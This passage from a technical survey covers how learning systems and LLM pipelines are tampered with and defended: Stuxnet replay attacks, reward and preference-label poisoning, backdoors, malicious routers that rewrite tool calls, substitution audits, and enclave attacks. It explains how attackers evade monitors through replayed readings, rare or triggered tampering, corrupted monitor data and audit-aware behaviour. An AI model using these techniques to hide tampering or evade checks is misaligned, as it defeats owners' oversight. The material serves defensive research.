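
Much of this research assumes that an attacker can alter either the sensors or the actuators, but not both. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in practice. It seems especially doubtful for goal co-option, because one host often handles both the commands and the readings. The host may also store a simulator of the victim's environment, which would give the opponent the model it needs.

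### Stuxnet

The best-known case of altered commands combined with false readings is Stuxnet, malware that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's thousands of centrifuges separated uranium by spinning at high speed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical analysis of the code, describes two attack routines. The earlier one tried to damage the centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them, and a simpler, later one changed their speed.

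The earlier routine took over industrial controllers that operated the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges each. The plant's own control program kept running, but only when the malware allowed it and without access to the real inputs and outputs. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. Langner (2011) notes that the security company Symantec confirmed his finding that the control program received fake, prerecorded inputs.

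Engineers call this a replay attack. The opponent doesn't need a model of the system, because they only have to record readings and play them back. But the recording can't respond to anything that happens later. In Smith's simulation, the false level rose when the operator raised the target, whereas a replay would have kept showing the old level. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* reports that the early version waited about 30 days for the enrichment process to become steady before it started recording, and this limitation may be why. Secretly varying the commands can expose a replay, because the recorded readings won't reflect the variation. However, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that adding such a signal does not expose an attack that was already undetectable.

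The attackers behind Stuxnet had the kind of access at Natanz that goal co-option requires, and the control program's inputs contained no sign that anything was wrong. Stuxnet didn't redirect a learning agent, though, because the controllers followed a fixed program.

False readings could not hide broken centrifuges, but centrifuges often broke at Natanz even without sabotage. Langner explains that the plant's protection system isolated faulty centrifuges while the rest kept running, and that operators were used to seeing isolated ones on their screens. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* cites officials who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. For 984 centrifuges, that would be up to about two a week, so a few extra failures might not have stood out.

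How much damage Stuxnet did is less clear. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. The evidence that it stayed hidden is stronger. Somebody submitted a sample of the early version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, and no antivirus company understood it at the time. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes an account of Langner's findings in which the simpler routine came years later and investigators discovered it fairly quickly.

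### Acting on rare occasions

An opponent can also avoid notice by tampering only rarely. iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* reports Symantec's view that the later routine would run the centrifuges too fast for 15 minutes, leave them at normal speed for at least 27 days, slow them down for about 50 minutes, then return them to normal. On that schedule, the speed was wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Someone who measured the true speed at 100 random moments would have had at most about an 8% chance of finding it wrong.

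Rare tampering can go unnoticed even if the evidence is obvious when the opponent acts, because nobody is likely to be looking then. This differs from tampering that is undetectable in Pasqualetti and colleagues' sense. If an opponent interferes on a share q of occasions, n random checks will all miss the interference with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 checks, that probability is about 90%.

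Rare events are even harder to see in an average. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 11 points per delivery on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Over 10,000 deliveries, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.02. If an opponent ruins one delivery, lowering its score by 100 points, the average falls by only 0.01.

The opponent usually does better to choose when to tamper than to do it at random times, as with a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears. The opponent can also wait for the decisions that matter most. Because this approach affects few decisions, it suits someone who can gain a lot from a single delivery or payment better than a shop's supplier who wants a small advantage in every recommendation.

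Attacks on no-regret learners become rare even if the attacker doesn't plan for this. An owner who starts checking late in training may see almost no tampering, even though the learner has already adopted the target policy.

### Editing data before training

An opponent who edits stored data before training doesn't have to disguise anything while the victim runs. After a model has learned from flipped preference labels, its outputs can reach users unaltered and every report of them can be true, so a monitor that compares commands with results will find no discrepancy.

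The opponent can corrupt the monitor in the same way if the owner builds it from stored data. Consider again the system that keeps 0.9 of its state. An owner who doesn't know the equation might estimate it from records of past operation. If an opponent has altered the records so that an extra 1 at each step looks normal, the owner will arrive at

next state = 0.9 × state + command + 1

The opponent can now add 1 to every command without falsifying any sensor readings. If the controller's commands stay the same, the readings settle 10 above their proper level. But the owner's model predicts exactly those readings, so the monitor raises no alarm.

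Aftabi and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem. They warn that historical data labelled as normal may contain records of attacks, and that a detector trained on such data can miss attacks and give many false alarms.

An opponent who edits the training data in advance must decide what the victim should learn before seeing the result, and may have no further access after the edit. A router, by contrast, can change its behaviour from one message to the next.

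### Access used only to observe

An opponent who only reads data does not change the system's behaviour. Readings arrive unaltered and commands take effect as intended, so no test of that behaviour can reveal the opponent.

Teixeira and colleagues classify attacks by what the opponent knows in advance, what it can read and what it can change. An opponent that can only read cannot disrupt a system, but it can gather what a later attack needs, such as a recording to replay. Li, Ding and colleagues warn in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) that attackers can use what they learn by eavesdropping to design attacks that are hard to detect. They say this risk has led researchers to look for ways to keep a system's workings private.

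In the earlier example, an opponent who guesses 0.85 can hide a deviation of only 1.5. If watching the commands and readings improves the estimate to 0.89, the opponent can hide a deviation of 5.5. *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems* (2021) accordingly treats the covert attack as a second stage, which begins once the attacker has a model of the system.

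The owner may find out that the opponent was watching only if the opponent uses the information, as happened with the credentials that Liu and colleagues planted in router traffic.

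## Finding tampering from data and behaviour

A test cannot expose tampering if the opponent controls everything the test relies on. To try to detect tampering, the owner therefore needs some information from outside the opponent's reach, such as an old backup, a few measurements taken by hand or a second copy of the model. The owner can instead aim to tolerate tampering by building a learner that does reasonably well even if some of its data is false, but may then never find out whether anyone tampered with it.

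### Spot checks against an independent copy

An owner who keeps a copy of the training data elsewhere can pick records at random and compare each with its copy. If an opponent has altered a share q of the records, the owner will find at least one altered record in n checks with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of records altered | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
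| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Spot checks therefore work well against bulk edits but poorly against targeted ones. The mildest attack in Entezami and Naseh's experiment flipped 6.25% of the pairs in the preference file, so 50 checks would have had a 96% chance of finding a flipped pair. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor by altering only 90 refusals in a file of 24,500 examples, and 300 checks would have had about a 67% chance of finding at least one. If the owner had suspected that refusals were the target, checking 300 of the file's 4,500 refusals would have raised that chance to 99.8%. With 22 altered refusals, checking only refusals raises the chance from 24% to 78%.

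The owner should compare files such as the robot's reward function or a verifier in full, because a sample could miss an edit to a single line, such as the walkway penalty or one of the verifier's conditions. A program can also quickly compare a whole data file with its backup, so spot checks are useful mainly when each check takes a lot of work, for example when a person has to judge an answer or walk to a shelf. The comparison has to run on a machine other than the captured host, and the opponent must not be able to predict which records the owner will pick.

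Without an exact copy, the owner needs far more checks. Suppose new annotators judge the preference pairs again, and disagree with 25% of honest labels and 75% of flipped ones. If the opponent has flipped a share q = 1% of the labels, disagreement rises only from 25% to 25.5%. It takes about 30,000 judgements for that rise to equal two standard errors, compared with 300 checks against a backup. The number of checks grows in proportion to 1/q with an exact copy and to 1/q² with noisy judgements. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports the same two rates for the number of queries needed to audit services that answer a share of requests with the wrong model.

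### How many verified rewards a learner needs

Finding an altered record doesn't repair what a learner has already learned from it. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that can, in any round, spend resources to get the verified reward for its chosen action instead of the reported one. The learner chooses among K actions for T rounds. The opponent sees every choice and reward and can change any reported reward to any value between 0 and 1.

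Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, has two phases. The learner first tries the actions and verifies every reward, until the chance that it has picked the wrong action as best is no more than 1/T. It then repeats the best action until the end and ignores all further rewards, so the opponent can falsify them without any effect. The expected number of verified rewards is of order

sum of log T / Δ² over the worse actions

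where Δ is the gap between an action's average reward and the best one. In the earlier example with averages of 0.8 and 0.5, the gap is 0.3. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives about 100 verified rewards for 10,000 rounds and only about 150 for a million. The learner's regret is then of order log T, as it would be for a good algorithm with no opponent, however much the opponent tampers.

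Rangi and colleagues prove that, for any learning method, if the number of verified rewards grows more slowly than log T, some attack pushes the regret above order log T. They also show that the classic algorithm UCB eventually tries every action at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives. These trials protect UCB from any attack whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than log T, so the opponent faces a similar minimum.

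The number of verified rewards needed depends heavily on the gap, which is unknown in advance. With a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the formula gives about 10,000 verified rewards for 10,000 rounds, so the learner might never finish its first phase. An alternative, Secure-UCB, avoids a separate first phase by mixing verification into UCB, and the number of verified rewards it needs is of the same order.

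An owner may also be able to verify only a fixed number of rewards, B. If the opponent can tamper without limit, the worst-case regret is then at least of order T√(K/B). With two actions, a million rounds and 200 verified rewards, that is around 100,000, again leaving out a constant. This bound is consistent with the earlier result because it describes the hardest problem for a given limit. Two hundred samples cannot reliably separate actions whose average rewards differ by much less than 0.1, so the learner may choose the wrong one for all million rounds.

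Rangi and colleagues offer another algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, for the case where the opponent's changes add up to at most C and the learner can verify at most B rewards. Over T rounds, the regret is roughly the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions. With a million rounds and 10,000 verified rewards, it stays around 10,000 even if C is 200,000. But the guarantee covers only opponents who must choose their changes before they see the learner's action, and an opponent on the host can usually see the action first. For opponents who can, the researchers sketch a method that works if the learner knows C in advance, but they leave the case of an unknown C open.

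All these results assume that verification always returns the true reward for the chosen action. Rangi and colleagues suggest verifying rewards through a secure channel to the environment or an audit. Neither helps if the opponent also replaces actions, because an honest inspector will report the true reward for an action the robot did not choose. The program that requests verification and chooses the best action must also run where the opponent can't edit it. The proofs cover only bandits, and the researchers leave reinforcement learning to future work.

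### Planning for a reward that may be false

Some defences have no verified rewards at all and rely on assumptions about the opponent. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the opponent makes the smallest change to the reward function that gives its target policy the highest score by a margin ε. They measure the size of the change by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The agent receives the altered reward function R̂ and knows how its actions change the state. It then solves

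max over policies π of [min over R of the score of π under R], subject to R̂ = attack(R)

The agent considers every true reward function R that such an opponent could have turned into R̂, and picks the policy whose worst result across those functions is best.

Suppose action A truly gives a reward of 0.8 and B gives 0.5, and the opponent wants B to look better by 0.1. The smallest change lowers A by 0.2 and raises B by 0.2, so the agent sees 0.6 and 0.7. From these, the agent can infer that the true rewards could be 0.6 + α and 0.7 − α for any α of zero or more. If it chooses B more often than A, its average reward falls without limit as α grows. A defended agent therefore chooses each action half the time, which gives an average of 0.65 whatever α is. An undefended agent would always choose B and get 0.5, while one that knew the true rewards would get 0.8.

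The opponent's tampering is detectable because it stops as soon as the target policy leads by the chosen margin, ε. In larger problems, every alternative whose score it had to lower ends up exactly ε behind the target policy. The defence finds those alternatives and requires the agent to favour them enough. Because these requirements are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, standard software can solve the problem efficiently. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the false rewards, so the owner can calculate a guaranteed minimum.

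The defence does not reveal whether there was an attack. If the honest rewards had been 0.6 and 0.7 from the start, an agent that suspected a margin of 0.1 would still alternate and earn 0.65 instead of 0.7. If it allowed only for margins up to 0.05, it would treat the difference of 0.1 as honest and always choose B, with no protection from the attack. An opponent who expects the defence can therefore beat it by using a larger margin than the agent allows for. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that a larger margin also requires larger changes to the rewards.

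An opponent who can edit the reward function directly can make large changes with little extra difficulty, so it has no reason to make the smallest one. Suppose there is a third action, C, whose true reward is 0.2. The opponent reports 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.49 for C. Only C's reported reward is now close to B's, so an agent using the defence divides its choices equally between B and C. The defence is supposed to guarantee an average reward of at least 0.495, but the agent gets 0.35, which is less than the 0.5 it would have got by obeying the opponent.

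Even against the assumed kind of attack, the defended agent's policy can do worse than the opponent's target policy. Banihashem and colleagues prove a bound on the loss when the agent's actions have little influence on which states it visits. They also show that when a more general form of that condition fails, the defended agent can lose more than an undefended one by any amount, depending on the true rewards.

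In simulations, the defence improved the true score whenever the assumed margin was at least as large as the real one. In a chain of four states, the best policy scored 0.34 and the defended agent 0.03. The undefended agent apparently scored −0.42, although the caption attaches that figure to the false rewards. The defence was weaker when random noise was added to the rewards after the attack, because the noise broke the exact ties that the defence looks for.

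### Robust algorithms against trained attackers

Other researchers have adapted standard learning algorithms to tolerate false rewards. For example, crUCB discards the highest and lowest rewards recorded for each action before averaging the rest. In their experiments with agents that learn in context, Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested three such algorithms, each against an attacker trained to beat it. The table compares the regret of these algorithms with that of the standard versions.

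| Problem | Ordinary algorithm | Regret | Robust version | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five separate actions | Thompson sampling | 94.3 | RTS | 92.5 |
| Five separate actions | UCB | 88.1 | crUCB | 82.5 |
| Ten actions with a shared formula | LinUCB | 35.2 | CRLinUCB | 35.4 |

The robust versions barely helped, even though the researchers had tuned them to perform better, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every pair. This fits the theory. Rangi and colleagues point out that an algorithm that sees only the reported rewards cannot in general keep its regret below the order of the total tampering. Here the attacker altered about 40% of all rewards, so that limit is too high to be useful.

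AT-DPT, the network trained against attackers, did much better on both problems, with a regret of only 2.5 on the linear one. What it learned in training about normal rewards is a kind of outside information, but it helps only if the opponent can't replace the weights that store it.

Natural policy gradient, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, did well in the small grid world with two goals despite having no special defence. Its reward fell by only about 5% under attack, from 241.7 to 228.9. The attacker could change each reward by at most 1 there, and the algorithm needed 100 episodes of practice on each task.

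Tolerance can also come from the task, as in the robust processes that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues identified, or from discarding influential records, as in the trimming defence for DPO. In either case, an owner who sees good performance still doesn't know whether anyone has access to the host.

### Secret signals and coded commands

A secret signal added to the commands can expose replayed recordings, but not a covert attack. In a covert attack, the opponent subtracts only the effect of its own interference from the readings, so they still contain the response to the secret signal.

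Changing the meaning of the commands works better. In the earlier example of a system that keeps 0.9 of its state at each step, the opponent adds 1 to every command, expects a deviation of 10, and subtracts 10 from the readings. If the controller secretly doubles each command and a device at the other end halves it on arrival, the controller's commands have the same effect as before, but the opponent's 1 arrives as 0.5 and causes a deviation of only 5. If the controller's commands stay the same, the reported level settles 5 below its proper value.

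The secret has to change over time. If the factor stays at 2, an opponent who records enough commands and readings can estimate a model that already includes the halving. The device that decodes the commands must also be outside the opponent's control, which rules out software on a captured host.

Taheri, Khorasani and Meskin (2025), in *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention earlier methods that depend on secrecy, including a watermark by Ferrari and Teixeira whose parameters the opponent is assumed not to know. Their own scheme is designed for an opponent who knows the code, but it relies on one command channel and two sensor channels that the opponent can't alter.

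An encoder mixes the commands at the controller, and a decoder at the plant recovers them. If an opponent alters an encoded command, the decoder spreads the change over several actuators. The design must make any change show up at one protected sensor as soon as its effect can appear, or at the other one step later. It must also prevent the opponent's next command from cancelling the delayed effect.

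Taheri and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated fighter aircraft with four actuators and three sensors. Without the code, an opponent who altered only the first command and the first sensor could keep the readings near zero while the aircraft became unstable. The opponent had to alter all three sensors to hide arbitrary changes to any other single command.

In the main test, the researchers protected the first command and the first two sensors, and let the opponent alter the other three commands and the remaining sensor. The attack was visible in the readings only when the researchers used the code, which worked even though the opponent knew it. The results are graphs of individual runs with sensor noise, and the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

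The simulation also shows only that the code exposed one attack. An opponent who knew the code could still design another that would stay hidden. The theorem requires that no combination of altered commands can escape both protected sensors. Each sensor supplies one equation, so this is possible only if the opponent alters at most two commands, and here the opponent alters three. In a linear system, three free signals can always be combined over time so that neither sensor shows an effect.

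### Running the same inputs on a trusted copy

Once the owner has frozen the warehouse robot's policy, a copy on a separate machine should give the same command for the same camera image. If the copy outputs "left" and the motors receive "right", somebody has altered the policy file or the command. The images must reach the copy by a route the opponent can't alter, because otherwise both machines will receive the same false images and give the same commands. A copy made after poisoned training will also match the original, since it has the same fault. A comparison on ordinary inputs won't reveal a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger.

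Two identical copies of a language model can give different answers to the same prompt because their output is partly random, so auditors compare many answers statistically. Most of the research concerns providers that substitute a cheaper model, but the tests could also help an owner discover that an opponent has replaced the weights.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several methods, including training classifiers to recognise each model's style. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart and about 80% for larger and smaller models from the same series. Cai and colleagues used the classifiers to distinguish models from quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Accuracy fell to between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing.

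Asking a model to identify itself worked no better. Models could name their family but not reliably their size or precision, and an added instruction to claim another identity usually defeated the test. A more general method, model equality testing, checks whether answers from the service resemble answers from the trusted copy as closely as answers within each set resemble one another. For smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantised copy.

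Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to its words, which allows stronger tests. But in March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed did not return them, and a router could also falsify those probabilities.

### Error rates in a recent audit

Honest providers use different settings, which complicates these comparisons. A provider may make word choices more or less random, discourage repetition or add standing instructions. Auditors who treat every difference as substitution will accuse honest providers, but they may miss real substitution if they allow for all these settings.

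*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by looking for a few odd answers in a batch. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer is:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise

A word's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method first finds the level of randomness that brings the average score as close to zero as possible. It then counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would normally produce.

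The researchers tested 26 honest services that offered one of two open models. They simulated dishonest services by mixing real answers from other models with answers they generated from the claimed model. Each audit used 200 requests, either short requests with fixed settings or ordinary ones with the provider's default settings. The table shows how often the method detected substitution at three rates.

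| Claimed model and requests | Substitute | Highest false-alarm rate | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 3.5% | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.2% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.3% | 29% | 89% | 100% |
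| Gemma-4-31B-it, ordinary | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 6.9% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

In 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and request type, the method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. It almost never caught one version of an older Qwen model, though it usually caught the same model from another provider. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including model equality testing, never caught 10% substitution by the main substitutes with the short requests. The company that developed the new method made this comparison, so independent tests would be useful.

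Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when substitution is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 services substitute models, and an audit catches all 20 but wrongly flags 6.9% of the honest ones. It would flag about 68 honest services, so only 23% of the flagged services would have substituted models. This estimate is pessimistic because 6.9% was the worst rate for any honest service. But repeating the audit might not clear an honest service, since its unusual settings could cause the same false alarm again.

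Rare interference is also harder to catch. If a router rewrites one answer in 1,000, a batch of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing a rewritten answer, and one odd answer may not be enough for the method to detect the interference. The experiments cover whole answers from another model, so they don't show how well the method would detect an inserted tool call.

A dishonest service may also recognise the audit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that identifies well-known test questions and answers them with the genuine model. Of the routers that Liu and colleagues caught, two injected code only under particular conditions, so some opponents already behave selectively. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Since *API-TAIL* needs only one answer to each prompt, an owner could presumably apply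 it to saved answers from real work, so the provider would have no special test to recognise.

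## Signatures, logs and trusted hardware

A statistical check can only make tampering seem more or less likely, but an owner can use cryptography to check some narrower facts almost with certainty, such as whether a file has changed since Monday. An owner can easily read too much into the results, though, and may then protect an opponent's changes.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 64-character hash for a file of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the owner records the hash of the warehouse robot's reward function on Monday and an opponent then cuts the walkway penalty from 5 to 3, a hash calculated on Friday will be completely different. The same check can show that someone has replaced the file containing a language model's weights.

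As with a backup, the owner has to keep Monday's hash and run Friday's calculation on a machine the opponent can't reach.

A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The training software could reject any reward function that the owner hasn't signed. But old signatures stay valid, so if the owner signed a version with a penalty of 3 and later raised it to 5, an opponent can put the old file back and it will still pass the check. Signatures also fail if the private key leaks. If LiteLLM had kept a signing key alongside its publishing passwords, the attackers who took the passwords could have signed their malicious versions.

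An append-only log records entries in order and exposes any later change to them. A simple way to build one is a chain of hashes:

c_i = hash(c_{i−1}, entry i)

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) uses a chain like this to protect language model answers sent piece by piece. Each value depends on every earlier entry, so an owner who has kept c_100 can tell whether anyone has altered, removed or reordered the first 100 entries. If the entries are approved reward functions, the owner can tell from the log that the version with the lower penalty is out of date. The log's operator could still show different histories to different people, so Xie and colleagues rely on outside observers to compare what they have seen of a public log.

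None of these tools can show whether a file was correct to begin with. Suppose a fine-tuning platform flips a user's preference labels when they arrive, as in Entezami and Naseh's experiment, and then hashes, signs and logs the result. Every later check will accept the flipped labels and reject the original labels if the user tries to restore them. The user can sign the file before uploading it, but the platform's training program then has to check that signature, and the user has no evidence of which program the platform is running.

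### What attestation adds

Attestation can supply that evidence. The program runs in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's operating system is not supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware hashes the program and signs a statement containing the hash, which is called the program's measurement. The signing key traces back to the hardware's manufacturer, so a user who knows the right measurement can check the statement from anywhere.

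In principle, an enclave could check the user's signature on the label file, train the model and sign the hash of the resulting weights. The user would then find out if the platform flipped any labels.

Xie and colleagues stress that attestation identifies a program without showing that it is harmless. A verifier that passes any answer containing the word "python" will still do so inside an enclave. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that compiling it gives the attested measurement. The program's inputs can also be false. If an opponent alters a camera image before it reaches the enclave, even a correct reward function will calculate the wrong reward.

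The table applies each tool to four things an opponent might alter.

| | Hash | Signature | Append-only log | Attestation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward function | Nobody has edited it since the owner recorded it | The owner approved this version | Which approved version is the latest | The host is running this code |
| Label file | The labels match the recorded copy | The owner approved these labels | When each correction entered the record | The training program checks the labels' signature |
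| Verifier and answer key | Both match the recorded copies | A developer approved both | Which version scored each training run | This code produced the scores |
| Model's output | A saved answer is unchanged | The provider sent this answer | Nobody has removed or changed saved answers | A known program produced or relayed the answer |
| What can still be wrong | Changes made before the hash | A deceived signer or a stolen key | False entries | A faulty program or false inputs |

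### AEGIS, step by step

An API router can rewrite tool calls because it decrypts every message. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a router called AEGIS, in which only a small program inside an enclave handles readable text.

1. The router's operator publishes the enclave program's source code, signs a description of the build and records it in a public log.
2. The user, or the user's coding agent, reads the code, compiles it and saves the measurement.
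3. At the start of a session, a small program on the user's machine, called the sidecar, sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns an attestation that contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate for the encrypted connection.
4. The sidecar checks all of these. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
5. If they pass, the sidecar sends the request over that connection. The host carries the encrypted data but can't read it.
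6. The enclave asks the host which account to use. The host checks the customer's credentials and names an account and a provider. The enclave finds the provider's address in a list built into its own code.
7. The enclave forwards the request unchanged and returns the response unchanged, piece by piece.
8. The enclave reports the number of tokens to the host for billing.

The random number stops the operator from replaying an old attestation, and the certificate hash ties the attestation to the current connection. The host can only name a provider, so it can't send the text to an address of its own. The fourth step protects secrets in the request, and a check after the response arrives would be too late to protect them.

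Xie and colleagues tested the four kinds of attack in Liu and colleagues' study: rewriting a tool call, replacing a software package with a malicious lookalike, making such changes only under chosen conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The attacks all require access to readable text, so AEGIS blocks them by design as long as its enclave is secure, but the test didn't measure how hard the enclave is to break.

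The trusted relay has 851 lines of code. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the closest open-source alternative has 10,434. A short program is easier to audit, and Xie and colleagues tested this in a pilot by planting ten faults in a minimal version. OpenAI's Codex found eight, Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm. One of the faults Codex missed let the host control which model a request named, so a user who relied on Codex alone could have approved a router that substitutes models. An operator who wanted to hide a fault would also probably disguise it better than the researchers did. The researchers don't present the pilot as proof that an audit finds every fault.

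AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with about a second for the model call. The same relay running outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. In tests with real providers, all 100 requests to each of three services succeeded.

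### What AEGIS leaves out

Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest. If the provider returns a malicious tool call, AEGIS delivers it unchanged. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware and side channels that leak information from the enclave.

The host can still see the size and timing of the encrypted messages. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed a model's answers from this information, and note that a router operator is well placed to do the same. The operator can also refuse to forward a request or choose which account pays for it.

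The sidecar's check in the fourth step may have a weakness too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, which found that an attacker could make a client that relies on attestation verify a legitimate server and then send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include one that Meta uses for WhatsApp. AEGIS also ties its attestation to the connection, but the article doesn't list it as affected, so it would need a separate test.

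### Responses signed by the provider

AEGIS needs no help from the provider. If providers signed their responses, users could detect changes without trusting the router or its hardware.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called sign-c, in which the provider signs only the parts of a response that an agent acts on, such as the tool's name and inputs. A small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the agent runs anything. The program is configured in advance with the routes that should carry signatures, so a router can't avoid the check by removing a signature.

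Signing the whole response would cause false alarms, because honest routers often reformat messages. Encrypting everything would hide the model's name, which the router needs in order to forward the request.

In one demonstration, the model gave Claude Code a correct fix for a security flaw, and a malicious router changed one function name, which restored the flaw. The developer's usual tests still passed. With sign-c, the local program rejected the change. It also rejected every altered response in the larger tests and accepted all 694 unaltered responses in another test. The checks added about 3 milliseconds to responses that typically took almost 18 seconds. But the signatures came from the researchers' own gateway, not from a provider's servers.

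Guan's AEX signs the whole response together with a hash of the request, so the user can tell whether a router changed either one. Routers with a good reason to alter a message can attach signed records of what they changed. In a prototype with a simulated provider, checking a response took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

In the earlier online shop example, the customer reads the answer as ordinary text, without a tool call, so a router could still change the answer to name a different kettle if the shop used only sign-c's signatures. (Luo and colleagues also offer optional message encryption.) AEX's signature would expose the change.

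Neither system covers what happens before the provider signs. Guan says that a signed response doesn't rule out a hidden prompt or prove which weights the provider used. If xAI had signed Grok's replies in May 2025, the replies about South Africa would still have carried valid signatures, because someone had changed the prompt before Grok answered.

| | AEGIS | Provider signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
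| Who has to adopt it | The router's operator and the user | The provider and the user |
| What the user has to trust | The hardware, the relay's code and the provider | The provider and its signing key |
| Whether the router can read requests | No | Yes, unless the user also encrypts them |
| Whether the router can change a tool call unnoticed | No, if the enclave is secure | No |
| Whether it exposes tampering at the provider | No | No |

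Xie and colleagues criticise signatures because the user can check them only after receiving a response. This is a weakness for secrets, which the router may already have copied by then. It matters much less for tool calls if the check happens before the agent runs them, as it does in sign-c. Provider signatures also have a clear advantage when the opponent owns the router's computer, because the signing key is stored elsewhere and physical access to the router doesn't help the opponent forge a signature.

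### Attacks on the hardware

An opponent who owns the host can physically open the machine. Several recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. Others need only software. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave technologies and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

| Attack | Made public | What the attacker needs | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
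| WireTap | 2025 | An interposer for older DDR4 memory | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | An interposer for DDR4 memory | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Equipment costing under $1,000 and control of the operating system | Attestation keys that work for SGX and TDX |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the motherboard's firmware | Access to SEV-SNP memory and forged attestations |
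| Root-seed extraction | May 2026 | Software only | A root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors |
| Mior | September 2026 | Software only | Access to SEV-SNP memory and forged attestations |
| DDRop | September 2026 | An interposer costing under $200 and control of the server's software | Control of TDX virtual machines and forged attestations |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built the equipment for their attack from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack works because these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically each time. By watching for repeated patterns while the machine signed an attestation, the researchers could work out the signing key. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an account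 in which the attack takes three minutes.

With one extracted key, the researchers could sign an attestation for any program on any machine, without an enclave. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check for protected AI computing by using an attestation from another computer while their own program ran unprotected. An opponent might therefore be able to buy a suitable processor, extract its key and use it to sign attestations for a tampered training program elsewhere, without opening the victim's host.

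In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploit a different weakness, which is that the processor can't tell whether encrypted memory is current. Their device discards chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as though it were new. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* gives the device's cost and reports that the attack had a more limited effect on AMD's technology.

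Intel (2025) treats interposer attacks as outside what its technology promises to prevent, and AMD takes the same position on DDRop. *TEE Anchor* (2026) partly supports this position, noting that someone has to install the interposer on the machine, which is harder in a guarded data centre. But the guards don't protect a customer whose opponent runs the data centre.

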